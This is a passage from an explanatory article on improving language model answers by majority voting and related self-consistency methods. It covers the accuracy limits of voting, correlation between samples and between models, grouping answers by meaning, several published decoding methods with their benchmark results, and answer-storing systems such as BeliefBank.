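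Accuracy can also approach the limit from above, so "ceiling" is a slightly misleading word. On a benchmark of only questions like B, one sample is right 30% of the time and the limit is zero. Accuracy can also rise and then fall. Suppose a model answers half the yes/no questions on a benchmark correctly 80% of the time and the other half 45% of the time. One sample is right 62.5% of the time and a vote over eleven about 68%, but with more samples accuracy falls towards 50%, because the easy questions reach their limit within a few samples while accuracy on the hard ones keeps falling.

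Meanwhile, the chance that the right answer appears among the samples grows as more are drawn. On Question B, ten samples include it 97% of the time (1 − 0.7¹⁰). Bay and Yearick call this probability "coverage". It is useful only to someone who can check answers, for example by running a program against tests.

### How high the ceiling is in practice

Bay and Yearick measured both quantities in published logs of two earlier experiments. The models are all from Meta, date from 2024 and are weak by current standards. The smallest has about a billion parameters.

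| Model | Benchmark | Samples per problem | One sample right | Vote right | Some sample right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | GSM8K (grade-school maths) | 10,000 | 77% | 87% | 100% |
| Llama-3-70B | GSM8K | 10,000 | 93% | 97% | 100% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | MATH-500 (competition maths) | 256 | 27% | 45% | 88% |

On MATH-500, the vote's accuracy plateaued by about 64 samples. The right answer appeared in more than half the samples on only 20% of problems, but the vote was right on 45%. So more than half of the vote's successes came on problems like Question A, where the model was usually wrong but its errors were scattered.

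Some of the rare right answers must be lucky guesses, as in the study by Gekhman and colleagues, so the 13-point gap between the last two columns for Llama-3-8B overstates how many more problems the model could solve.

The gap was smaller for newer models in an experiment with far fewer samples. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) gave 150 competition problems to three open reasoning models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. A vote over 16 samples was right 78.4% of the time, and the right answer was among the 16 in 87.7% of cases. When the vote was wrong, the right answer was present only 43% of the time (95% confidence interval 32% to 56%), so for more than half of the errors, no way of choosing among those samples could have helped.

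They also checked whether more samples from the same model would correct the vote, drawing eight more and replacing the original answer only if at least five agreed on a different one. This rarely changed anything, and it never did when they required seven or eight to agree. The proof implies this result for questions on which the vote has already settled. But when the original vote was wrong, most often no answer appeared five times in the new samples. Many of these errors seem to come from problems on which the model had no firm answer, rather than from a popular wrong answer as on Question B.

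Bay and Yearick suggest stopping after a number of samples on the order of the "effective number of answers", which is 1/Σp², or one divided by the chance that two samples agree. It is 4.5 for Question A and 2.2 for Question B, and the median on MATH-500 was about 13. They add that a vote gets nearly all of its benefit within a small multiple of this number. This is a loose guide. On Question A, five samples give 60% accuracy and 40 give 99%. The 40/35/25 election has an effective number of only 2.9, but 101 voters still fail to elect the correct option almost a third of the time. The number of samples a vote needs depends mainly on the gap between the top two answers, which can be narrow even when the effective number is small.

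### Repeated samples are independent

For a fixed question, samples from one model are independent, because each starts from the same prompt and uses fresh random numbers. Wrong votes are therefore not caused by correlation between samples, though they are often explained that way, with the claim that 40 samples from one model contain much less information than 40 separate opinions. A coin that lands heads 60% of the time will usually give more heads than tails, even though the tosses are independent. In the same way, the vote on Question B is usually wrong because the model's most probable answer is wrong.

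Bay and Yearick tested this on the MATH-500 data, which came from five separate runs of 256 samples per problem. If something in a run made its samples succeed or fail together, a problem's success rate would vary between runs more than expected by chance. They estimated a correlation of 0.0007, which is practically zero.

Samples become correlated when a researcher pools results from different questions. For example, a benchmark might have two questions, one that the model gets right 90% of the time and another that it gets right 10% of the time. If the researcher picks one at random and draws two samples, each is right 50% of the time, but both are right 41% of the time (the average of 0.9² and 0.1²). If the samples were independent, both would be right 25% of the time. One right answer suggests that the question was the easy one, which makes a second right answer more likely. The correlation,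 ρ, is (0.41 − 0.25)/0.25 = 0.64.

This kind of correlation limits how precisely repeated samples can measure a model's average accuracy. Let s be that average, and count each sample as 1 if right and 0 if wrong, which gives it a variance of s(1 − s). The variance of the total over n samples is the sum of n such variances and n(n − 1) covariances, each equal to ρs(1 − s). Dividing by n² gives the variance of the measured accuracy:

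s(1 − s) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

Independent samples would give s(1 − s)/n. The n correlated samples are therefore worth as much as

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones, a number that can never exceed 1/ρ. The formula comes from survey research, where people in the same household tend to give similar replies. For Llama-3-8B on GSM8K, Bay and Yearick estimate ρ at 0.47, so 10,000 samples on one problem say about as much about the model's average score as two samples on two different problems. Someone who wants to measure that average should use more problems.

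The formula can't be used to predict how well voting works on a question. Suppose a model answers every question on two benchmarks correctly exactly 40% of the time. The questions are equally hard, so ρ is zero and n_eff equals n on both benchmarks. Voting will raise accuracy to 100% on the first benchmark if its errors are scattered as on Question A, but will lower it to 0% on the second if each question there has a single wrong answer that the model gives 60% of the time. Measures based only on whether answers are right can't distinguish these benchmarks, which differ in how their wrong answers are distributed.

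### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, is a standard mathematical form of the idea that many fallible opinions can add up to a reliable one. It concerns a choice between two options, one of them correct. If voters are right or wrong independently of each other, and each is right with the same probability of more than one half, then a majority becomes more reliable as the (odd) number of voters grows, and its chance of being right tends to 1. The argument above about adding two samples proves the first conclusion, and the law of large numbers proves the second.

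Applying the theorem to a language model's average accuracy greatly overestimates how well voting works. Llama-3-8B is right on 77% of samples on GSM8K. If every sample on every problem had an independent 77% chance of being right, a vote over 25 samples would be right more than 99% of the time. Voting over 10,000 samples actually reached only 87%, because 77% is an average over problems that the model nearly always gets right and others that it usually gets wrong.

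Juries have the same difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that secret ballots stop voters from influencing each other but don't make their votes statistically independent, because voters share influences. Jurors hear the same witnesses and may share a language, method or set of assumptions. If one juror is wrong, the witnesses were probably misleading, so the others are more likely to be wrong too.

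We can restore independence by considering each set of circumstances separately. Once we account for everything the jurors have in common, including a convincing witness who lied, knowing that one juror is wrong doesn't help us predict whether the next one is. But then the competence assumption fails, because jurors who hear a convincing liar are probably wrong more often than right. The encyclopedia calls this a fundamental tension between independence and competence. If we separate the circumstances finely enough to make the votes independent, there will almost always be some in which the voters are right less than half the time.

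Condorcet's two assumptions, that votes are independent and that each is more likely to be right than wrong, don't both hold when a language model answers the same question many times. For a given question, the samples are independent, but on some questions the model is wrong more often than right. Over a whole benchmark, the model may be right more often than not, but the samples are no longer independent because those on the same question tend to succeed or fail together.

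A later jury theorem does not require voters to be competent in all circumstances, only to be more often competent than incompetent, in a precise sense. Larger groups are still more accurate, but their accuracy approaches a limit below 1. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this limit is the probability that the circumstances favour the truth, plus half the probability that they favour neither side. If each question counts as a set of circumstances, this limit is the modal ceiling for questions with two answers.

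Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, reaches the same limit and concludes that correlation between voters doesn't by itself give voting a permanent error rate. If shared influences make voters better on some occasions and worse on others, but never worse than chance, the probability that the majority is right still approaches 1 as the group grows, though more slowly. Voting has a permanent error rate only if some shared influence can push the whole group below chance, and the rate equals the probability of that happening.

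### Votes from different models

Using different models instead of repeated samples brings back the correlation between voters, because models trained on similar text tend to miss the same questions. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used the formula for n_eff to measure this in nine models from seven developers. The models had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine votes were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to no more than about 2.6. The majority was right 72% of the time, whereas a simulation of independent voters with the same individual error patterns predicted about 94%.

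The effective number of votes measures only how much the group's vote share would vary from one question to another. It doesn't measure whether the models' errors fall on the same wrong answer, which decides a vote among several options. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a multiple-choice test of 15 models, the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. When errors concentrate on one answer, as on Question B, adding voters who share them makes that answer more likely to win.

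## Voting on sentences and long answers

Normalising the text is enough for comparing years or multiple-choice letters, but not whole sentences, because a model can express one fact in many ways. Suppose someone asks when the bridge in Question A opened, without asking for a fixed format, and gets these five samples:

1. "It opened in 1931."
2. "The bridge opened in 1931."
3. "The bridge opened in 1929."
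4. "The bridge opened in 1929."
5. "The bridge opened in 1931, after four years of work."

Three of the five give 1931, but each in different words, so a count of identical strings would elect 1929 with two votes.

### Grouping answers by meaning

In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) put two answers in the same group if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be too. They used the groups to measure how much a model's answers vary in meaning, a quantity they call "semantic entropy". A program can also use the groups for voting, by returning an answer from the largest group.

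A small language model trained to compare sentences tests for entailment. It takes two answers, each with the question in front, and labels the relationship between them as entailment, contradiction or neutral. Then it does the same in the opposite direction. The answers go into one group only if both labels are "entailment". The question has to be included because "Paris" makes no claim by itself, but as a reply to "What is the capital of France?" it means the same as "The capital of France is Paris".

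Ten samples form 45 pairs, and each pair needs a comparison in both directions. The program usually makes fewer comparisons, because it checks a new answer against only one member of each existing group. This shortcut relies on A matching C whenever A matches B and B matches C. Sameness of meaning has this property, but a classifier's labels don't always have it. When Kuhn and colleagues checked the classifier against 300 answers they had labelled by hand, it was right 92.7% of the time on trivia questions and 95.5% on questions about a given text.

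In the bridge example, answers 1 and 2 entail each other, and answers 3 and 4 are identical. Answer 5 entails answer 1, but not the reverse, because answer 1 omits how long the work took, a detail the question didn't ask for. Answer 5 therefore forms its own group, and the vote is a two-to-two tie between 1931 and 1929, even though three of the five answers give the correct year.

Real classifiers also separate a short answer from a longer one that adds no detail. In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) paired short correct answers with much longer ones, such as "It is Paris." with a full sentence naming Paris as France's capital. Entailment classifiers gave these pairs an average similarity of 0.29, although answers with the same meaning should score close to 1.

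An alternative is to turn each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that a model computes so that similar texts get similar lists. This tends to cause the opposite mistake, treating contradictory answers as the same. Hoche and colleagues took correct answers and changed only the key fact in each, and a general-purpose embedding model gave the contradictory pairs an average similarity of 0.91. Contradictory answers such as "The capital is Paris" and "The capital is Madrid" share a topic and most of their words. The researchers trained an embedding model to place two correct answers to a question close together and a correct and an incorrect one far apart. Existing methods for detecting wrong answers performed better with this model in 120 of 126 comparisons.

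Entailment classifiers can also merge answers that differ. *Anchor and Check* (2026) audited 200 pairs that one small classifier had merged and found that 8% of the merges were clearly wrong. On two sets of short factual questions, agreement predicted errors slightly less well when answers were grouped by this classifier than when they were grouped by matching normalised text, so grouping by meaning isn't always worthwhile for short answers. The problem is much worse for code. *Functional Entropy* (2026) reports that entailment put all the sampled programs into a single group for over 80% of Python and SQL tasks, while grouping the programs by what they do produced many more groups.

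Human judgment is the best available standard for such groupings. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) found pairwise agreement of 0.79 to 0.89 between automatic groups and those made by human annotators, whether the automatic method used a large language model, an entailment classifier or embeddings.

Mutual entailment becomes nearly useless for grouping longer answers. It is all or nothing, as *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024) points out, so one extra claim is enough to separate two answers. If two answers make ten claims each, and each claim has an independent 90% chance of matching, all ten match only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). With answers of several paragraphs, nearly every sample would be alone in its group.

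### Universal Self-Consistency

The simplest method is to let the model judge. *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation* (Chen, Aksitov and colleagues, 2023) introduced it. The program draws several samples, usually eight, and gives them to the model in a new prompt with an instruction to select the most consistent one. It then returns that sample unchanged. This takes one more model call than drawing the samples alone, and the prompt for that call gets longer with every sample. The method needs only finished text, so it works with any chat model.

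The researchers tested Google's PaLM 2-L and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, both now outdated. On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often answer with common misconceptions, the share of truthful answers rose from 62.1% with greedy decoding to 67.7% when the model chose among its samples for PaLM 2-L, and from 79.8% to 82.5% for GPT-3.5. Picking a sample at random gave 62.9% and 80.6%. On two sets of maths problems, where an ordinary vote is possible, the accuracy of the model's choices was within 0.7 percentage points of the vote's. Accuracy on GSM8K fell when the model chose among 16 samples instead of eight, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the longer prompt and the model's imperfect counting.

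They also tested summaries of government reports, scoring them by how many words they shared with an expert's summary. Choosing the most consistent summary raised the score from 38.8 to 40.2, but asking for the most detailed one raised it to 42.4. The score rewards coverage and doesn't measure whether a summary is true.

Models may not follow the instruction well. Thirukovalluru, Huang and Dhingra (2024), in *Atomic Self-Consistency for Better Long Form Generations*, observed that the model picked the first response on the list most of the time, and *Training-free LLM Verification via Recycling Few-shot Examples* (2025) found signs of a similar position bias in GPT-4o-mini. Chen and colleagues had shuffled the responses five times and seen almost no change in the scores. That test can't rule out the bias, because the first response in a shuffled list is a random sample, so a model that always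 chose it would also get steady scores. Chen and colleagues' better evidence is that the chosen responses were more truthful than random ones.

Oh and Lee measured how often the model's choice belonged to the largest group among ten samples. Averaged over seven benchmarks, the rate was 79% for Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 75% for a random choice. For Llama-3.3-70B, the figures were 90% and 86%.

Ontalvilla, Azkune and Ormazabal (2026) also report unfavourable results for Universal Self-Consistency in *Agreement in Representation Space for Open-Ended Self-Consistency*. They tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B with up to 256 samples. On news summaries, the method did slightly worse than choosing a sample at random with both models. On programming problems, Llama's accuracy was 66.0% for a random sample and 70.0% when the model chose among eight, but only 67.5% when it chose among 128. A prompt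 with 256 samples was too long for the model's input.

Their own method groups the samples by embedding and returns the one closest to the centre of the largest group. Its performance improved or held steady as the number of samples grew. On MATH-500, it raised Llama's accuracy from 52.8% to 63.9% with 256 samples, but an ordinary vote on the extracted final answers reached 71.9%. When a long response ends in a short answer, extracting that answer and voting on it is better.

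### Sample and Select

Choosing one whole response means keeping its errors. *Self-Consistent Decoding for More Factual Open Responses* (Malon and Zhu, 2024) introduces Sample and Select, which builds an answer one sentence at a time. The method draws five samples from the prompt, stopping each at the end of its first sentence. It scores the five sentences by the words they share, adds the highest-scoring one to the answer, and draws five candidates for the next sentence, all continuing from the text chosen so far. The finished answer may not match any single full sample.

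For a sentence *i* with mᵢ words, the score is

score(i) = (1/mᵢ) Σⱼ Σₖ 1(word j of sentence i appears in sentence k)

where *k* runs over all the sampled sentences, including *i* itself. Suppose there are only three: "The bridge opened in 1931", "The bridge opened in 1929" and "It opened in 1931". In the first sentence, "opened" and "in" appear in all three samples and the other three words in two, so the score is (2 + 2 + 3 + 3 + 2)/5 = 2.4. The second scores 2.2 and the third 2.25, so the first wins.

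The score measures shared wording, which is only a rough guide to shared facts. If the samples were "The bridge opened in 1929", "The bridge opened in 1934", "It dates from 1931" and "Traffic first crossed in 1931", the first two would each score 2.0, and the last two would score 1.25 and 1.6. The method would therefore choose a wrong year, even though 1931 is the only year that appears twice.

Scoring takes almost no time, so the method needs about as much computation as drawing five full samples, provided that the software stops each candidate at the end of the sentence. The rounds must run in sequence because each sentence depends on the previous one.

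Malon and Zhu tested Llama 2 (13 billion parameters) and Mistral-7B on summaries of 175 articles from each of two news collections. They compared the method with greedy decoding, beam search (which extends several of the most probable partial texts at once) and several methods designed to reduce hallucination. For Llama 2, the method raised an automatic score for whether the article entails the summary from 0.447 with greedy decoding to 0.619 on the first collection, and from 0.356 to 0.522 on the second. Beam search did better in three of four cases on a different automatic test, based on asking questions about the text.

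Human ratings of Llama 2's summaries showed a smaller gain. On the first collection, raters found no error in 74.7% of their sentence ratings, compared with 69.0% for beam search, and 4.6% of sentences were unsupported, compared with 8.5%. On the second, the two methods were nearly equal at 74.1% and 73.9%. These tests measure whether a summary is faithful to an article the model was given, so they provide little evidence about questions the model must answer from memory.

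### Integrative Decoding

Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Integrative Decoding*, combine the samples at every token. The program first draws *k* samples. It then builds *k* new prompts, each of which contains the original prompt, one of the samples, and the original prompt again with a request to answer once more. The model processes these prompts side by side and computes a separate set of probabilities for the next token after each one. The program adds up the logarithms and picks the token with the largest total:

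ŷₜ = argmax_y Σⱼ log p(y | ŷ₁ … ŷₜ₋₁, [x; rⱼ; x])

Here x is the original prompt, rⱼ is the *j*th sample and ŷₜ is the *t*th token of the new answer. Every copy receives the chosen token, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. A model tends to repeat the claims of an answer already in its context, so each copy gives higher probability to tokens that agree with its own sample, even if the wording differs.

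Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so one copy can block the majority's choice by giving it a very low probability. Suppose two copies give 1931 a probability of 70% and 1929 a probability of 20%, while a third gives them 1% and 90%. The product is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.0049 for 1931 and 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.036 for 1929. The program writes 1929, although two of the three copies give 1931 a higher probability.

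Cheng and colleagues tested six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on TruthfulQA and on writing short biographies. For the biographies, they asked the models for five achievements of each of 250 computer scientists and used GPT-4 to check the claims against Wikipedia. The table shows the percentage of truthful answers on TruthfulQA and of accurate claims in the biographies. "USC" stands for Universal Self-Consistency and "ID" for Integrative Decoding.

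| Model | TruthfulQA, greedy | USC | ID | Biographies, greedy | USC | ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 50.7 | 46.3 | 55.9 | 16.2 | 16.7 | 17.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 53.4 | 56.8 | 63.4 | 26.6 | 27.9 | 42.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 74.9 | 76.6 | 78.8 | 18.6 | 18.8 | 22.6 |
| Qwen2-7B | 56.3 | 58.3 | 60.0 | 29.1 | 28.8 | 35.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 68.1 | 71.0 | 77.1 | 37.2 | 42.2 | 52.4 |
| GLM-4-9B | 58.5 | 61.5 | 65.1 | 28.7 | 28.0 | 36.2 |

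Even in the best result for the biographies, almost half of the claims are wrong. In one example, greedy decoding listed five achievements of the computer scientist David Parnas, three of them false. The four samples also contained false claims, but these differed between samples, and all five claims in the combined answer were true.

Chang, Cao and Lin (2025), in *Monitoring Decoding*, independently tested both methods on three models and four benchmarks, with much less favourable results. Integrative Decoding did worse than greedy decoding in nine of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, and Universal Self-Consistency did worse in six. On TriviaQA, Integrative Decoding raised Llama-3-8B's score from 72.4% to 77.0%, but lowered Llama-2-7B's from 64.8% to 59.3% and Gemma-2-2B's from 54.0% to 41.7%. It also did worse than greedy decoding on maths problems with all three models, though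 its inventors had not designed or tested it for maths.

The two studies contradict each other most directly on TruthfulQA with Llama-3-8B. Cheng and colleagues report a rise from 53.4% to 63.4%, while Chang and colleagues report a fall from 43.6% to 41.9%. The two groups used different judges, and Chang and colleagues used only half of the questions. Both groups were also promoting their own methods, and Cheng and colleagues tuned the number of samples on separate validation questions. The gain therefore seems to depend on the set-up, so a developer would need to measure it on the intended model and task.

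Integrative Decoding is slow. With four samples, Cheng and colleagues found that it took 11 times as long per token as greedy decoding, compared with nine times for Universal Self-Consistency. With eight samples and different software settings, Chang and colleagues measured nine and 12 times for the two methods. Integrative Decoding also needs the model's probabilities at every step, so it can't run on a service that returns only finished text.

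### Latent Self-Consistency

Oh and Lee's method, Latent Self-Consistency, returns one of the original samples, as Universal Self-Consistency does, but finds it by comparing embeddings. After each finished sample, the program adds six special "summary tokens" and lets the model process them. The average of the model's internal activations at these tokens becomes the sample's embedding. The similarity Sᵢⱼ between samples *i* and *j* is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. Each of the N samples then gets the score

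wᵢ = (1/(N − 1)) Σⱼ exp(Sᵢⱼ / 0.5), over every j other than i

and the program returns the sample with the highest score.

The exponential favours a sample that is very similar to some of the others over one that is moderately similar to all of them. A sample with similarities of 0.9 and 0.1 to two others scores 3.6, while one with similarities of 0.5 and 0.5 scores 3.3, though the average similarity is the same. An optional extra step estimates the size of the largest group of similar samples and ignores everything outside it.

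The summary tokens have to be trained for each model. Oh and Lee trained them on sampled responses to maths, trivia and general-knowledge questions, so that responses with the same final answer got similar embeddings and responses with different answers got dissimilar ones. Training changes only the tokens and leaves the rest of the model as it was. Once trained, the tokens add very little computation, because the model has already processed the response that comes before them. Choosing among ten samples added at most 0.9% to the time needed to generate them, compared with 7% to 18% for Universal Self-Consistency. The developer needs access to the model's internals to use this method.

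The method usually picks the most common answer. Averaged over the same seven benchmarks as before, its choice belonged to the largest group of matching answers 93% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B, 96% for Qwen3-8B and 97% for Llama-3.3-70B. For long answers, GPT-4.1 decided which group was largest. On short answers, the method's average accuracy was within 0.3 points of an ordinary vote's.

The gains in truthfulness were much smaller. These are the percentages of truthful long answers on TruthfulQA, without the optional step.

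| Model | One sample | Universal Self-Consistency | Latent Self-Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.9 | 44.2 | 43.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 43.6 | 43.1 | 44.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 48.0 | 50.6 | 48.8 |

With both Llama models, the method that was less reliable at finding the majority answer gave more truthful answers. Oh and Lee suggest that Universal Self-Consistency sometimes benefits from the model's judgement about which answer is better, even when that answer isn't the most common. This result would also be expected on questions about popular misconceptions, because the most common answer is often wrong and finding it more reliably doesn't help. None of these comparisons includes a model as strong as the best ones of 2026, so it is unknown how much the four methods would help those models.

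### Rare truths and shared falsehoods

In a vote on a short answer, such as a year, every sample answers the same question, so a sample that doesn't give 1931 gives a different answer. A long answer can leave out a fact without contradicting it. If a biography omits a prize, a program that counts mentions still treats the omission as a vote against the person having won it.

Suppose a model mentions a true but minor detail in 10% of its answers and a popular falsehood in 80%. A program samples ten answers and keeps any claim that appears in at least three. The true detail appears in at least one of the ten answers 65% of the time, but the program keeps it only 7% of the time. It keeps the falsehood more than 99.9% of the time.

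Thirukovalluru and colleagues measured this trade-off with ChatGPT on QAMPARI, a set of questions that each have many right answers. They drew 50 samples per question, then took one sample and removed the items that too few of the other samples mentioned. This raised the share of listed items that were right from 21.4% to 24.2%, but lowered the share of all right answers that were listed from 13.8% to 12.5%.

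Atomic Self-Consistency recovers some of the missing items by pooling all 50 samples. It splits each sample into sentences or list items, groups similar ones, keeps the groups that are large enough and merges them into one answer. This found 20.5% of the right answers, and 23.0% of the items it listed were right. Keeping every right item that appeared in any sample would have found 40.1%, so the vote discarded about half of the right answers the model had produced.

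A lower threshold keeps more true items and more false ones. The researchers also tried replacing the vote with a check against Wikipedia passages. That raised the share of right answers found to 29.8%, but the lists grew to 41 items on average, and only 13.4% of the items were right. Asking the model about each item separately would show whether it had left the item out or disagreed with it, but they judged that this would take too many calls.

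Methods that write a new answer can lose even more. Cheng and colleagues tested Fine-Grained Self-Consistency, which asks the model to extract what the samples have in common and write a new answer from it. On requests for long, detailed descriptions, it raised the share of Llama-3-8B's claims that were true from 90.0% to 92.5%, but lowered recall, a score for the number of true claims, from 70.7 to 47.3. Integrative Decoding avoided this loss. Its answers had 92.2% of claims true and a recall of 77.7, perhaps because every copy of the prompt contains a complete answer, which leads the model to write another of similar length.

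None of these methods removes a falsehood that most of the samples share. In an example from Chang and colleagues, the model assigns the false token "24" such a high probability that even its most consistent sample contains it. Replacing that one token with "It" produced a correct answer. Their method finds such tokens by comparing the model's probabilities with those of a much larger model, which provides information that the samples don't contain.

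Building an answer piece by piece can also spread a falsehood. If Sample and Select accepts the false sentence "The bridge opened in 1929", all five candidates for the next sentence continue from it. Four of them might then include the claim that the bridge celebrated its fiftieth anniversary in 1979. Their agreement would not be evidence for that date, because the date follows from the false sentence they all share.

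## Holding a model to its earlier answers

A vote starts over each time someone asks a question. A program that stores earlier answers can keep later ones consistent with them, often using only a single sample, but it can also preserve a mistake.

### Three ways to store answers

The simplest program draws one sample the first time it receives a question, stores it, and returns it whenever the question is repeated. Its answers to the same question then agree 100% of the time. Accuracy stays at 40% on Question A and 30% on Question B because the stored answer is still a single sample. But two companies that each run their own copy of the program agree with each other only as often as two single samples do.

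With a running count, the program draws one new sample each time a question is asked, adds it to that question's tally and returns the answer with the most votes. If there is a tie, it keeps its previous answer. The 40th person to ask therefore gets the winner of a vote over 40 samples, which tends to be the model's most probable answer, although the program draws only one sample for that request.

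The drawback of this improvement is that answers can change. They never change the second time the question is asked, because one new sample can at most tie with the first. The third time, the answer changes if the two newer samples agree with each other but not with the first. This happens in 15% of cases on Question A and 22% on Question B. On Question A, the change corrects a wrong answer in 9.6% of all cases and replaces the right one in 2.4%. On Question B, it corrects a wrong answer in 6.3% and replaces the right one in 11.1%, so the changes do more harm than good.

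Suppose a small programming error makes the program record the answer it returned instead of the one it sampled. The second time the question is asked, the tie rule returns the first answer again, which then has two votes. No single new sample can ever overtake it. By the 40th time, the tally shows 40 votes to none for an answer based on one sample.

| What the program records | A, 1st asking | A, 40th asking | B, 1st asking | B, 40th asking |
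|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first answer only | 40% right | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Every fresh sample | 40% | about 99% | 30% | about 2% |
| Every returned answer | 40% | 40% | 30% | 30% |

Counting returned answers causes problems even if the program still draws new ones. Suppose that at the *n*th asking it draws a fresh sample with probability 1/*n*, and otherwise repeats one of its earlier replies at random. An answer that has come up twice is then twice as likely to be repeated as one that has come up once, so answers that happen to come up early tend to keep coming up. One store may settle on the right year for Question A and another on a wrong one. Averaged over many such stores, accuracy stays at exactly 40%, because every reply is either a fresh sample or a copy of one, and the choice of which to copy doesn't depend on whether it is correct.

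A developer who wants both stable answers and the accuracy of a vote can sample 40 answers the first time a question is asked and store the most common one. On Question B, though, the stored answer will almost always be wrong.

### Reworded questions and facts that change

A store only helps if the program can match a new question to one it has already answered. Matching the exact text would treat "When did the bridge open?" and "What year did the bridge open?" as different questions, each with its own stored answer. Matching by embedding can wrongly treat "When did the bridge close?" as the same question. A wrong match does more damage in a store than in a single vote, because the store repeats the error to everyone who asks later. Comparing the questions by entailment is safer but slower. When a match is doubtful, drawing a new sample is the cautious choice.

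Some answers also go out of date. If a store has 100 votes for a country's former prime minister, a newer model that always names the current one has to answer 101 times before the stored answer changes. A store that keeps the first answer is worse, because it would never change. A developer can give each entry an expiry date, start a new count for each version of the model, or leave out questions whose answers depend on the date or on who is asking.

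### BeliefBank

The stores above treat each question separately, so they can't detect that two stored answers contradict each other. *BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021) combines a store with logical rules that connect the answers. Each entry, called a belief, contains a sentence such as "a poodle is a dog", a label of true or false, and the model's confidence between 0 and 1. The rules, called constraints, have weights. For example, the rule that if X is a dog then X has a tail might have a weight of 0.8. Another rule might be that nothing is both a bird and a fish.

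The full system works as follows.

1. It receives a batch of yes/no questions. For each one, it picks three stored beliefs about the same animal or plant and puts them in the prompt.
2. The model answers, and the system stores the answer with its confidence.
3. After the batch, a solver looks for the set of true/false labels that conflicts least with the model's answers and the constraints.
4. The system changes any stored label that the solver has flipped, and uses the updated beliefs in the prompts for the next batch.

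The solver handles a standard computing problem called weighted maximum satisfiability, or MaxSAT. It minimises the total penalty

λ Σᵢ wᵢ · 1(belief i is flipped) + Σⱼ vⱼ · 1(constraint j is broken)

where wᵢ is the model's confidence in answer *i*, vⱼ is the weight of constraint *j*, and λ sets how much the model's answers count relative to the constraints.

Suppose λ = 1 and a model gives two answers, that a swallow is a bird (confidence 0.6) and that a swallow is a fish (0.9). Two rules, one in each direction and each with a weight of 1, forbid this combination, so keeping both answers carries a penalty of 2. Flipping "bird" carries a penalty of 0.6 and flipping "fish" 0.9, so the solver flips "bird" and keeps the wrong answer, that a swallow is a fish. Now add a third answer, that a swallow is a songbird (0.9), and a rule that songbirds are birds (0.8). Flipping "bird" would also break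 this rule, raising its penalty to 1.4, so the solver flips "fish" instead and corrects a mistake that the model made with high confidence.

Putting the model's earlier answers in the prompt can also correct mistakes. The model in the study answered that swallows have gills, but got the question right when the prompt included its earlier answer that a swallow is not a fish. The system selects the most relevant earlier answers by using the constraints to find those that would conflict most with a "yes" or a "no" to the new question.

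An earlier draft, *Enriching a Model's Notion of Belief using a Persistent Memory* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021), illustrates both steps with ten beliefs about swallows. The model got four wrong, and its answers classed a swallow as both a bird and a mammal. Asking again with relevant beliefs in the prompt corrected two of the four, and the solver then corrected another, leaving one wrong. According to the draft, updates can also introduce new errors.

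For the final paper, the researchers used Macaw, a question-answering model, on 12,525 statements about 85 animals and plants. They measured accuracy by F1, which combines the share of "true" answers that are correct with the share of true statements that the system labels true. Consistency is the share of applicable constraints that the answers satisfy. These are the scores after all ten batches.

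| System | Accuracy (F1) | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 69.3 | 72.5 |
| Random beliefs about the same animal or plant in the prompt | 77.8 | 72.3 |
| Most relevant beliefs in the prompt | 79.5 | 81.0 |
| Solver only | 85.8 | 96.0 |
| Most relevant beliefs and solver | 86.6 | 97.0 |

Accuracy and consistency did not move together. Random beliefs about the same animal or plant raised accuracy by more than 8 points and left consistency unchanged. After one batch, the solver had raised consistency from 73.2 to 98.2, but accuracy only from 69.2 to 72.3. With few stored answers, it could remove contradictions but had little evidence about which of the conflicting answers were wrong. Accuracy rose as the store filled up.

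Much of the improvement came from human knowledge outside the model. The researchers took most of the constraints from ConceptNet, a public database of everyday facts, and filtered them by hand. The constraints also suited Macaw's tendency to call false statements true. Macaw recognised about 98% of the true statements, but only about 54% of the statements it called true were true. For example, it agreed that a poodle is a bathroom. Constraints that forbid two labels at once change a "true" to a "false", which is usually the right correction for such a model. A model that tended to call true statements false might gain less.

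The solver also turned some right answers into wrong ones. The model correctly answered that a rat is not a cat, but it also answered that rats catch mice and have tails. Several weak rules linking such features to cats added up, so the solver changed the answer to say that a rat is a cat. Stored mistakes also caused new errors through the prompts. After the system had stored the false belief that a poodle is not a mammal, the model changed its correct answer that a poodle is a dog.

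Correcting a few early entries can help with later ones. When a person corrected all the false beliefs after the first batch (six on average), final accuracy and consistency each rose by 2 points, not counting the corrected beliefs.

### Estimating the constraints

Writing rules by hand is practical for animals and plants, but not for every subject. Mitchell, Noh and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference*, replaced the rules with an entailment classifier, the same kind used to group answers by meaning. Their method, ConCoRD, does not store answers permanently. It takes a batch of questions, collects several candidate answers to each, and chooses one per question so that the chosen answers are consistent with each other.

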